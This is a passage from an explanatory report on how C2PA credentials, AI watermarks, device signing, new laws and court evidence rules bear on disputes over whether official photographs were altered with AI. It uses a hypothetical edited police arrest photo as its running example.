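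The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked each with Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta. They then signed the same images with two manifests. One recorded that a generative model had created the image. The other recorded only that a photo editor had edited it, and left out the field for the type of source. Both manifests were valid because C2PA's rules do not require signers to disclose the use of AI.

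When the researchers loaded one of the pictures into the Verify tool, it displayed the version with the first manifest as AI-generated and the version with the second as human-edited. In both cases, its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. A commercial certificate would not trigger that warning. The credential does guarantee that the statements are unchanged, but people may assume that they are also complete.

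This could happen to the arrest photograph. Suppose the press officer uses an AI tool to make the man appear to weep. The tool adds a watermark and a manifest, but the manifest is lost when somebody sends the picture through a social network. The press officer then opens that copy in another editor, crops it and exports it with a new credential. The new credential lists the crop but not the AI edit, so only the watermark indicates that AI was involved.

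Nemecek and colleagues propose that tools read both signals and compare them. Their joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark found? | Result of the joint check | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way | 500 |
| No | Yes | AI image without a signed record | 500 |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | AI image, honestly labelled | 500 |
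| Yes, but it does not mention AI | Yes | Contradiction | 2,000 |
| Yes | No | Ordinary signed picture | None |

Of the 2,000 contradictory images, 1,500 had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The watermark has 256 bits, and the check counted it as present if at least 75% of them matched. Even in the worst-damaged image, about 90% of the bits matched. If the bits are independent, an unmarked image would reach 75% by chance less than once in a trillion tries.

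The perfect score comes from a laboratory test in which the researchers added the watermarks themselves, so they knew which one to look for. They used a single, unusually robust watermarking method and tested only one kind of media. In practice, a checker would have to query several companies' decoders. If the watermark is too weak to survive, the misleading manifest is the only evidence left, and the joint check would pass the picture as an ordinary signed one. Nemecek and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous than a contradiction between the manifest and the watermark.

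The test also included no signed photographs from a camera, so it did not measure how the check treats genuine ones. The check would probably not find watermarks where there are none. But a photograph lightly retouched with AI might carry a watermark that its manifest does not mention, and the check would flag it just as it flags the weeping man. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for an existing watermark before it issues a credential. That would catch the omission at signing, but people would still have to judge whether the AI edit mattered.

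### Making a genuine photograph read as AI

An attacker can exploit the same ambiguity in the other direction. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because it makes a genuine picture look artificial or an artificial one look genuine.

Suppose the neighbour has published a photograph that shows the man calm. Someone who wants to discredit it uses an AI editor to remove a leaf from the steps, and posts the result. The editor signs the new file and accurately records that it used AI on part of the picture. If a platform then labels the picture only "AI", people may dismiss the calm face along with the leaf. The credential is cryptographically valid and the label is true, but the label misleads because it omits that AI changed only part of the picture.

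Young and colleagues recommend displaying the edited region and a thumbnail of the original, which would counter this attack. Viewers would see an outline around a patch of the steps, far from the man's face, and could decide that the edit was trivial. A tool that only reads the watermark cannot help them, because a watermark shows that AI was used but not where. The display would also expose the press officer's edit, since the outline would surround the face.

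A credential can outline the edited region only if the editing software recorded that region and the platform kept the manifest, and most platforms do not keep it. Even then, if the AI model redrew the whole photograph to remove one leaf, an outline around the leaf would mark the change the user requested, not everything that changed. The thumbnail would still show a calm man in both versions, which is the point in dispute.

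Young and colleagues present the attack as feasible but do not claim to have observed it. In the dispute over Netanyahu's café video, a light edit was apparently enough to make a detector flag genuine footage, which shows that the effect is realistic. The best answer to such an attack is the neighbour's own untouched file, if he has kept it.

### An issuer that signs its own false picture

Suppose the police force protects its keys, uses certified software and timestamps its files promptly, and the lawyer's tool checks for revocation. The press officer can still make the weeping version in a program that keeps no records, open it in a certified editor, and publish it with a valid credential in the force's name.

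A careful lawyer would notice that the history starts with the editor and contains no record from a camera, but that is also true of many legitimate pictures. C2PA acknowledges that a history may have gaps, and argues that a picture can still be "trusted based on the signer" of its newest credential. That rule is reasonable for a reader who trusts a newspaper, but it is circular in a dispute with the police, because the lawyer's complaint is that he does not trust the signer.

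Microsoft's high-confidence results depend on the signer in the same way. Young and colleagues write that Microsoft could affirm that the statements in a file's manifest were accurate if it generated and signed the file on its own servers. An outsider who distrusts Microsoft would have little reason to accept that assurance.

The force could also deceive people by staging the scene. A certified camera would sign a true record of what was in front of it, so the file would contain no false statement. C2PA does not claim to prevent this.

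Better cryptography would not help the lawyer, whose dispute is with the force, because the force issues the credential and controls everything that goes into the signature. Fixing the timestamps, revocation checks and excluded sections would protect the photograph only from outsiders.

The signature does make it harder for the force to disown an altered photograph. If the neighbour's video later shows that the man was calm, the force cannot easily blame a prankster for the version that shows him weeping, because that version carries the force's signature. It could claim that its key was stolen, but the lawyer would then ask why it never had the certificate revoked.

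## Which cameras, publishers and governments sign their images

The lawyer can use a signature against the police force only if the force signs its photographs, and few public bodies do. Cameras that sign their images have been on sale since 2023, and a handful of broadcasters now use credentials every day. But hardly any pictures on news websites still carry credentials when they reach readers, and the British government began testing credentials on some of its content only in October 2026.

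### Cameras and phones

In October 2023, Leica began selling the M11-P, the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, for about $9,200. Sony, Canon and Nikon then added signing to some of their professional models. All of these cameras sign ordinary photographs, not only AI edits, but the makers intended the feature for newsrooms. Sony's still cameras sign only after the owner installs a separate licence. Canon launched its service in 2025 for news organisations that use the EOS R1 or EOS R5 Mark II. Nikon suspended its service because of the fault in the Z6 III and does not appear to have resumed it.

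Signed video is newer than signed still photography. The Japanese columnist Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, calls Sony's PXW-Z300, from 2025, the world's first camcorder to support C2PA. Sony has since extended video signing to some mirrorless cameras and to its Cinema Line. Editing and broadcast systems lag behind. Adobe Premiere supports credentials, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to edit reports do not, and a broadcaster would also need support in its archive, video servers and encoders. Kodera considers still photographs further along because more of those that reach broadcasters now carry credentials.

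An officer at an arrest is more likely to be holding a phone than a camera. Google's Pixel 10 signs every picture from its camera app, and Google also signs edits made in its Photos app. The Pixel's manifests include IPTC's standard label for how a picture was made. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in 2025, adds credentials to pictures that its AI tools have made or edited but not to ordinary photographs. If the force used that phone, a credential on its arrest photograph would suggest that someone had edited it with AI. A missing credential would be little evidence against AI editing, since the press officer could have used other software.

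| Maker | Models that sign | What they sign | Extra cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P (2023) and some later models | Ordinary photographs | None beyond the camera |
| Sony | Some professional still cameras; PXW-Z300 and some other video cameras | Ordinary photographs and video | Licence needed for still cameras |
| Canon | EOS R1, EOS R5 Mark II | Ordinary photographs | Separate service, first offered to news organisations |
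| Nikon | Z6 III | Nothing since September 2025 | Service suspended |
| Google | Pixel 10 | Every picture from the camera app, and edits in Google Photos | None |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 | Only pictures that its AI tools made or edited | None |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographs taken in a special mode, under Apple's own system | None beyond the phone, from $1,199 |

### Apple's digital negative

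Apple stayed out of C2PA, the industry's scheme, for years. In 2024, 9to5Mac reported that Apple recorded AI edits in a photograph's ordinary metadata, even when the user had removed only a small detail. On September 9, 2026, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, its own non-C2PA system for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models.

The photographer has to switch Apple's phone to a Reference mode before taking the picture. The phone then restarts the camera sensor in a state where its software cannot change any pixels, and the sensor signs the raw data itself. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor creates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it. A separate security chip signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom. Apple compares the signed file, which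 nobody can view yet, to a film negative.

The phone also records a time before and a time after each picture. It fetches a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, then fetches another after taking the picture. Apple guarantees that the capture happened between the two times (Apple, 2026). If the officer photographed the arrest at 14:02, the tokens might read 13:51 and 14:03. A police force could not then produce a new picture a week later and pass it off as the original. C2PA's trusted timestamp provides only the later limit.

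To see the picture, the user sends the negative to Apple's servers. The servers check the signatures, process the negative just enough to make it viewable, and sign the result with the same signature used for every Reference Image. The user then has the normal photograph, which anyone can edit, and a fixed version to compare it with in the Photos app.

This comes very close to the reference original that settled the disputes over Levy Armstrong and Xi. If the officer had used Reference mode, the lawyer could compare the picture of the man weeping with the one of him calm, and would have to trust Apple, which has no interest in the arrest, rather than the police about which came first. The police would still decide whether to use the mode, develop the negative and hand over the result. They could also try photographing a screen that shows the altered picture. Apple runs a fraud check on the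 raw sensor data, but Gregory notes that its technical paper does not specify whether the check tests for pictures of screens.

At launch, Apple did not offer Reference Image in China, and users in the EU could develop and view the images but not take them. Apple has released tools that let other developers build viewers, but only for its own operating systems.

Apple defends its separate approach by arguing that C2PA systems attach their records after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. The manifest that lists the crop but omits the AI edit is an example of such a failure. The objection is fair, but Apple's alternative contains no list of edits, so viewers have to find the differences by eye. A changed expression is easy to spot, but a figure erased from a dark doorway is much harder.

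Apple also changed its position on AI edits. Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, reported in late October that the update puts Google's watermark into images from Apple's Image Playground app and some photographs edited with AI. Apple had promised the watermark for "most edited images", depending on the edit, so a photograph without it may still have gone through Apple's AI tools. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) notes that the iPhone cannot read the watermark it adds.

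### Broadcasters and news publishers

France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025. IPTC calls it the first news provider in the world to sign its daily output routinely. The signed video files are on a special page of the broadcaster's website, where viewers have to go to check a bulletin.

Two more broadcasters described their experience at a summit in Tokyo on October 13, 2026. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster disclosed that it had used C2PA in production for a year (IPTC, 2026). Suspilne's speaker was the board member responsible for production and technology, according to the programme published by the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU). Kodera concludes from the summit that people once hoped credentials would expose fakes,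 but now that fakes look real, the pressing task is to sign what is genuine. This lesson fits official images well.

Other projects are closer to demonstrations. According to IPTC, CBC/Radio-Canada shot a video about an industry summit in Toronto in April 2026 on a Sony camera that signs its footage, edited it in Premiere with an added AI clip that Adobe's software had signed, and then signed the result as publisher. Sony and Reuters have shown a similar process for live footage. These examples show that the parts can work together, but not that a newsroom could use them together on a busy evening with footage from five sources.

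Kaptur, which covers the picture industry, reported that the Toronto meeting drew 109 people from 67 organisations, who had largely stopped debating whether provenance mattered and were discussing how to implement it. They expected little help from the platforms. IPTC's account of the meeting included the headline "Big tech is not going to help us", from its report on the keynote by Angela Pacienza, executive editor of Toronto's Globe and Mail.

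A public broadcaster's signature could matter in a dispute with a government even if the government signs none of its own images. If a news camera that signs its footage had filmed the arrest, the lawyer would have an original to compare with the official image, from an organisation that has no part in the case and could lose its reputation over a false picture. He might doubt a broadcaster funded by the same government, but less than he doubts the police.

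### What reaches the reader

Since June 2026, IPTC has run a monthly check of how much metadata survives in news photographs. It takes up to 20 recent articles from each of more than 500 publishers and downloads only the lead photograph from each article. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that lead photographs are the most likely to have kept their metadata, so the sample should overstate how much metadata survives on publishers' sites overall.

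In the July run, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) carried a C2PA manifest, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one was on a file that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three, and Canva, a design service, two. No camera maker or news organisation had signed any. Since the largest group came from an AI company, a reader who found a credential on a news image that month was more likely looking at an AI illustration than a verified record.

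The share has risen since. In the November 1 run, 0.54% of 7,350 images (about 40) carried a manifest, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026).

These percentages don't measure how many photographers sign, because a publisher's systems may have removed the manifest. IPTC acknowledges that its program can rarely distinguish pictures whose metadata was removed from pictures that never had any. Removal probably explains many of the missing manifests. In September, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata, although digital cameras write the time and model into every file by default. Software that removes those details would usually remove a manifest too.

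Results are mixed compared with older surveys. In 2019, the watermarking company Imatag measured the same publishers and found that 31% of The Washington Post's images carried a credit. In 2026, the lead photographs that IPTC sampled from the paper had no metadata at all. USA Today went from 0% to 95%, which shows that a large publisher can fix its systems if it chooses to. Across four runs in 2026, however, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, while 18 went from some to none.

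Metawatch covers news publishers only, so nobody can read off it how often a ministry's or police force's pictures carry credentials.

### Governments

On October 6, 2026, the British government announced that it was testing Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* invites the public, journalists and fact-checkers to load that content into Adobe's free Inspect tool, which shows who created it, whether somebody edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

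The announcement overstates what the technology can do by telling readers they can check that content "has not been misleadingly altered". A credential cannot show whether an edit misleads, and Inspect rejected the Arizona Secretary of State's unaltered picture after a year. The trial would be useful mainly against forgeries in the government's name, but testing part of the output for a few weeks will not lead people to expect a credential on every ministerial statement.

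Arizona's election office and the British government are the clearest cases of public bodies signing their own images. The more common approach is to rely on rules for staff. The US Department of Defense, for example, has had rules against altering photographs since 1995, but readers cannot tell from a published picture whether staff followed them.

The White House, Trump, Kensington Palace and the Westbrook police all published disputed pictures, and none offered a credential as evidence. One of them may have signed a file whose manifest the platform then discarded, but it could still have produced the signed copy when the dispute began. The White House had no reason to do so, because the signature would have tied it to a picture that its spokesman called a meme.

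### What the law requires

Besides the marking duty for makers of AI tools, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has since August 2, 2026 required anyone who uses these tools professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the picture is artificial or manipulated. The Act defines deepfakes to include AI-manipulated images that resemble real people or events and would falsely appear authentic. Its definition of a user, or "deployer", expressly includes public authorities.

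A European police force that posted the weeping version without a label would therefore probably break the law. The Act makes an exception for uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, but a social media post about a finished arrest does none of those things. Calling the picture a meme would not help much, because the Act relaxes the duty for satire only where the satire is evident, and even then it requires some disclosure.

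The Act has larger gaps. Article 50's disclosure duty applies only to AI, so a press officer who painted the tears by hand would not be covered. The Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state can decide how far regulators can fine its public bodies, and no European regulator is likely to pursue the White House.

The Commission's AI Office has also published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they meet their marking duties. Signatories must offer free detection, including through an interface that other software can use. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, expects this requirement to let independent developers build one tool that checks an image for many companies' marks, even after a platform has stripped the metadata. Such a tool would have left The Intercept's reporters less uncertain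 about which software to suspect, but it would not have prevented Google's checker from giving contradictory answers.

California has provenance rules for AI providers, online platforms and device makers. Since August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images their systems create and to offer a free checker. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to avoid knowingly removing provenance data, as far as feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option of embedding a hidden record of the device and the time of capture.

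| Law | Who has the duty | Applies from | Would it reach a government's own altered photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Makers of AI tools | August 2026 | Indirectly, if the office used an AI tool that marks its output |
| EU AI Act, disclosure of deepfakes | Professional users of AI, including public authorities | August 2026 | Yes, with exceptions for law enforcement and defence |
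| California, AI providers | Providers with over a million monthly users | August 2026 | Indirectly, through the tool |
| California, platforms | Large platforms | January 2027 | Indirectly, by keeping evidence on the posted copy |
| California, capture devices | Makers of cameras and phones | January 2028 | No, but it would make signed originals more common |

Only the EU's disclosure rule applies to the office that publishes the picture. The other rules make an outsider more likely to find a trace. A press officer who wanted to leave no trace could use an office computer to run a small open model, whose maker is exempt under California's threshold. The platform where the officer posted the image would then have no provenance data to preserve.

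Critics of marking mandates worry more about the effect on witnesses than on press officers. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, cites a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker who sends an anonymous clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group abroad, unaware that her editing software adds her name to every file she exports. WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's standard. Even without names, someone who collected a photographer's credentials over several months could work out where the photographer had been.

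WITNESS nevertheless supports transparency rules for AI, and helped draft the EU's code. To address the risk, it proposes designing the tools so that people can trust a picture without knowing who took it. Gregory, who works there, credits Apple with doing this, because every Reference Image carries the same signature and an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from one phone. The neighbour who filmed the arrest needs that protection, since he may have to go on living near the officers he filmed. The police force needs much less of it, because the public has to know which force issued a photograph but seldom which officer took it.

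## What courts and the public accept as proof that an image is genuine

Evidence that satisfies a court can fail to convince the public, and vice versa. If the weeping man goes on trial and the prosecution wants to show the jury the arrest photograph, a judge decides whether jurors may see it, and both sides can demand files and question witnesses. Thousands of people outside the courtroom have already seen the picture and drawn their own conclusions without hearing from anyone.

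### How a photograph reaches the jury

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have similar rules. Under Rule 901, whoever offers an exhibit must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. National Law Review lists traditional ways to do this, including testimony from a witness with knowledge, comparison with an item known to be authentic, and distinctive characteristics of the exhibit.

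A judge lets jurors see a photograph if a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not to be genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. The jurors then decide how much weight to give it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules of evidence, calls this a low standard in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

An edited arrest photograph could easily meet a standard that relies on a witness recognising the scene. An officer could truthfully testify that he was there, that this is the man he arrested, and that these are the steps of the house, because a localized edit leaves most of a picture unchanged. The standard is better at catching a wholly invented scene, which a real witness would not recognise. To expose the altered face, the man's lawyer would have to ask the officer whether the man was crying, or put the man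 himself on the stand.

The test also depends on what the side offering the image claims it is. If the lawyer offered the same photograph to show that the force had smeared his client, he would only need to prove that the force had posted it. The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would be authentic if offered as the picture the White House published.

### Certified files

Rule 902 lists exhibits that need no witness to authenticate them. They include publications that purport to come from a public authority, and judges have applied this category to material on government websites. The rule therefore helps to prove only who issued an official image, which the man's lawyer does not dispute.

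Two newer categories cover digital files. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* sets out their text. Rule 902(14) admits data copied from a device or file if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy and a qualified person certifies this. This usually means comparing hashes. For example, a police technician would copy the camera's memory card, calculate the hashes of the original file and the copy, and sign a certificate that they match.

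Comparing hashes would have exposed the mix-up over two copies of a video that Forensic Magazine described. But matching hashes show only that the copy is identical to the file on the card when the technician copied it. If the press officer had already saved the weeping version to the card, the hashes would still match.

Rule 902(13) admits records from an electronic process that produces an accurate result, again with a certificate from a qualified person. A Content Credential seems to fit this rule. Someone who understands the camera app would certify how it writes and signs a manifest, and the prosecution could offer the manifest without calling that person to testify. The other side could still object, because under the rule's notes, which Furman quotes, such a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Nikon's revoked certificates and the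 replaceable timestamps that Golaszewski and colleagues found would support that objection.

Credentials should still be more useful in court than online. Social networks strip manifests from the copies they display, but a lawyer can ask a judge to order the force to hand over the original file with its manifest intact.

### AI output as evidence

The best-known ruling on AI-processed images, in *State v. Puloka*, concerned a video that everyone knew AI had changed. The case was a triple-homicide prosecution in King County, Washington. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the footage was blurry, so the defence hired an expert to sharpen it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The judge excluded the sharpened version on March 29, 2024.

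Washington courts apply the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. In a case involving video enhanced with Topaz's AI software, the judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software, although film-makers widely use it (Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*). The judge also found that the software used opaque methods to represent what the AI model "thought should be shown" instead of what happened, and that arguing over those methods could lead to a long trial within the trial (Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*).

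*Puloka* is a trial court decision and does not bind other judges. But its reasoning applies directly to a press officer who admits using AI and claims it only sharpened the photograph, because a sharpening tool of this kind invents detail the camera never recorded. The same reasoning could hurt the man's case, because many commercial detectors are also proprietary and his lawyer would have to show that forensic examiners accept them.

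A party might offer a detector's score without an expert. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but Furman writes that it does not clearly apply when a person who merely "pressed the button" presents a machine's output. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such cases. The May 2026 version would require the party offering AI output to show that it is reliable, ordinarily through an expert, and to notify the other side.

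The draft's notes list factors for a judge to consider, several of which match known weaknesses of detectors. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. For the arrest photograph, that would mean tests on small facial edits, where detectors have done worst. Another is whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system. Restricting a detector to trusted partners, as Young and colleagues recommend, might make it more resistant to attackers but would make its results harder to use in court.

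Proposed Rule 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. Public comment on an earlier version ended in February 2026. The evidence committee declined to advance the rule in May, and in June the committee above it sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

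The US Department of Justice opposed the rule in a February letter, arguing that courts had handled machine output well for years and that supporters had offered only a handful of anecdotes. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, in effect, that prosecutors already present AI output without experts. The department calls itself the nation's largest litigator, so it would bear much of the burden of a stricter rule. That is a reason to discount its view somewhat, but its point that nobody has counted the cases is fair.

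### Claims that an exhibit is a deepfake

In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court recently considered how much a defendant must show to have a video excluded as a possible deepfake (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not reconstruct the file's history.

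The court upheld the conviction. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to authenticate the video. The defence pointed to well-known examples of deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

The result is reasonable, since a rule that excluded every video without a digital history would exclude most of what victims and bystanders can offer. The victim's testimony is evidence that the video is genuine because so many details in the scene matched what she knew, but it would be weaker evidence against a localized edit. Someone who pasted another man's tattoo onto a genuine video would leave the bedroom and the clothing unchanged. Nothing in Brown's account suggests that this happened in Iowa.

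Furman's committee has a draft rule for such disputes, Rule 901(c). A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an exhibit "in whole or in part" would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. If the party did so, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one.

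In the arrest case, the neighbour's video would easily meet the challenger's burden. A detector's flag alone might not, because how much it should persuade a reasonable person depends on how likely alteration already seemed. A flag combined with the man's sworn denial would have a better chance. Once the burden was met, the force would need more than an officer's word. The draft's notes explain that a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine, and something close to this happened to the Westbrook police when they defended their photograph of seized drugs. A signed camera file with a prompt trusted timestamp would be much stronger evidence at this stage.

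The draft covers only generative AI. If the press officer had painted the tears by hand with a paintbrush tool, the ordinary low standard would apply. The committee has asked for advice on whether to cover all AI, but that would still leave out such an edit.

| Rule | Status | What the offering side must show | What it would establish about the arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | In force | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what they claim | That the jury may see it |
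| 902, official publications | In force | That it purports to come from a public authority | That the force published it |
| 902(13) | In force | A certificate that an accurate electronic process made the record | That the manifest is what the camera app produced |
| 902(14) | In force | A certificate that the copy matches its source | That the exhibit is identical to the file on the card |
| 707 | Draft, sent back for study | That AI output is reliable, ordinarily through an expert | Whether the jury may see a detector's score |
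| 901(c) | Draft, held in reserve | After a supported challenge, that the exhibit is probably authentic | That the judge thinks the face is probably genuine |

### How often courts meet deepfakes

The committee is holding Rule 901(c) in reserve mainly because few judges have needed it. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial and bankruptcy judges (U.S. Courts, 2026). Of the 931 who responded, 15 had seen a party challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it only once. Thirteen of the 15 were district or magistrate judges, and nine of those 13 had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

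Among judges who had not dealt with a challenge, 55% of those who answered favoured amending the rules, compared with five of the 15 who had. Fifteen is too few to conclude much, but the result fits the Department of Justice's view that existing rules work. Of the judges without this experience, 82% would require the challenger to offer some support first. When they described what they would want, 42% mentioned minimal evidence such as an affidavit, 35% an argument for the suspicion, and only 3% an expert.

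The survey counts challenges to evidence, so it misses successful fakes, which nobody challenges. One judge told the researchers about an informant who gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person being indicted. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The record of the innocent person's case contains no ruling on whether the evidence was real.

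A challenge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the image. In a 2023 New York civil case, also in the survey, a party accused the other side of using a manipulated video but submitted its expert's report too late, so the court's order offers little guidance on the substance.

Some fakes are crude enough for a judge to spot. In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County, California, threw out a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The witness in the video had a monotonous voice, a blurry face and repeated expressions. A judge would have much less to notice in a photograph with one carefully changed face.

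This is a problem for the whole system because the evidence rules rely on people to recognise fakes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University argue that the rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they cannot (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

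### Canada and international investigations

Canada has gone further in its written guidance, though mostly by explaining existing rules. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released updated, non-binding guidelines to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines apply established principles, such as chain of custody (a record of who has held an item) and cross-examination (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

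The guidelines warn judges against accepting fabricated evidence and against letting people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They advise judges neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The Iowa court took essentially the same position. Ontario is going beyond guidance by drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and its rules committee expected the text in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

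War crimes investigators have a harder time proving that a video is genuine, because they often rely on footage from strangers they can never call as witnesses. The United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 to set standards for such work. An investigator who finds a video online should save the file, the web address, the page's source code and the time of collection, and immediately calculate a hash. To verify the video, the investigator examines who posted it, the file's technical data, and whether the scene matches other information such as maps and satellite images.

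The Protocol is a set of professional standards, so following it does not guarantee that a court will admit the evidence. Its advice on collection would still help the man's lawyer. If he follows it to capture the force's post on the first day, the force cannot quietly replace the picture later and deny having posted the weeping version.

### The liar's dividend

The "liar's dividend" is researchers' term for the advantage people gain when they can call genuine evidence fake. American judges have some power to stop this. According to Furman, they can exclude evidence offered only to suggest that nothing can be believed, and in 2019 a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because the defendant had not connected it to his own case. Judges can also restrain lawyers. In 2021 a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment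 for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured what politicians gain by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, they gave more than 15,000 American adults stories about real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. Some of the responses made this false claim, either to create doubt about what was true or to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

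Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. An office accused of publishing an altered photograph therefore has an incentive to lie, since an honest admission like the Westbrook police's may lose it more support than a lie would.

But the claims worked against written reports and were largely ineffective against video, which is encouraging for the neighbour who filmed the arrest. That result may not have lasted, because the study appeared online in early 2024, before convincing AI video was common, and viewers in 2026 have much better reason to think that a video could be fake. The study also did not test photographs. The claims could fail against photographs, as they largely did against video, because people can see the event for themselves, or they could work, as they did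 against text, because people know that photographs are easy to edit. Nor did the study test a different kind of lie, in which a public body defends its own altered picture.

### What labels do to belief

Provenance labels could reduce the liar's dividend by giving people something to check. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, an online experiment, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain images and videos like those on social media. They measured how provenance information changed participants' trust in the posts and how accurate they judged the posts to be. The team included Andy Parsons of Adobe, which helped to create Content Credentials.

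Provenance information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. This would help with the arrest photograph if a platform displayed the record of the AI edit. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest pictures, confusing the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

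That second finding matters because genuine pictures can have invalid provenance records, as the one from Arizona's election office did. Showing the public only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues recommend, would avoid many of these false alarms. They also call for standard displays based on research, which suggests that little is known about which designs work.

Labels that only mention AI can lower belief in true content as well as false. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that the labelled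 headlines were written entirely by AI. The experiments did not test photographs, but the same assumption could lead viewers to dismiss a genuine arrest photograph labelled for AI use when AI had only removed a leaf.

In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. If the same applies to images, the patchy labelling that Indicator found on social networks may make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

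All three labelling studies measured quick judgements by people with no stake in the picture. Partisans in a real dispute may react less to a label, or only to a label that suits them, and a credential offers little to someone who isn't asking whether a clip is real. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told the Associated Press that some opponents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement may watch fake clips of people defying its agents as "fan fiction" or wishful thinking (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*).

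### Why the two audiences reach different answers

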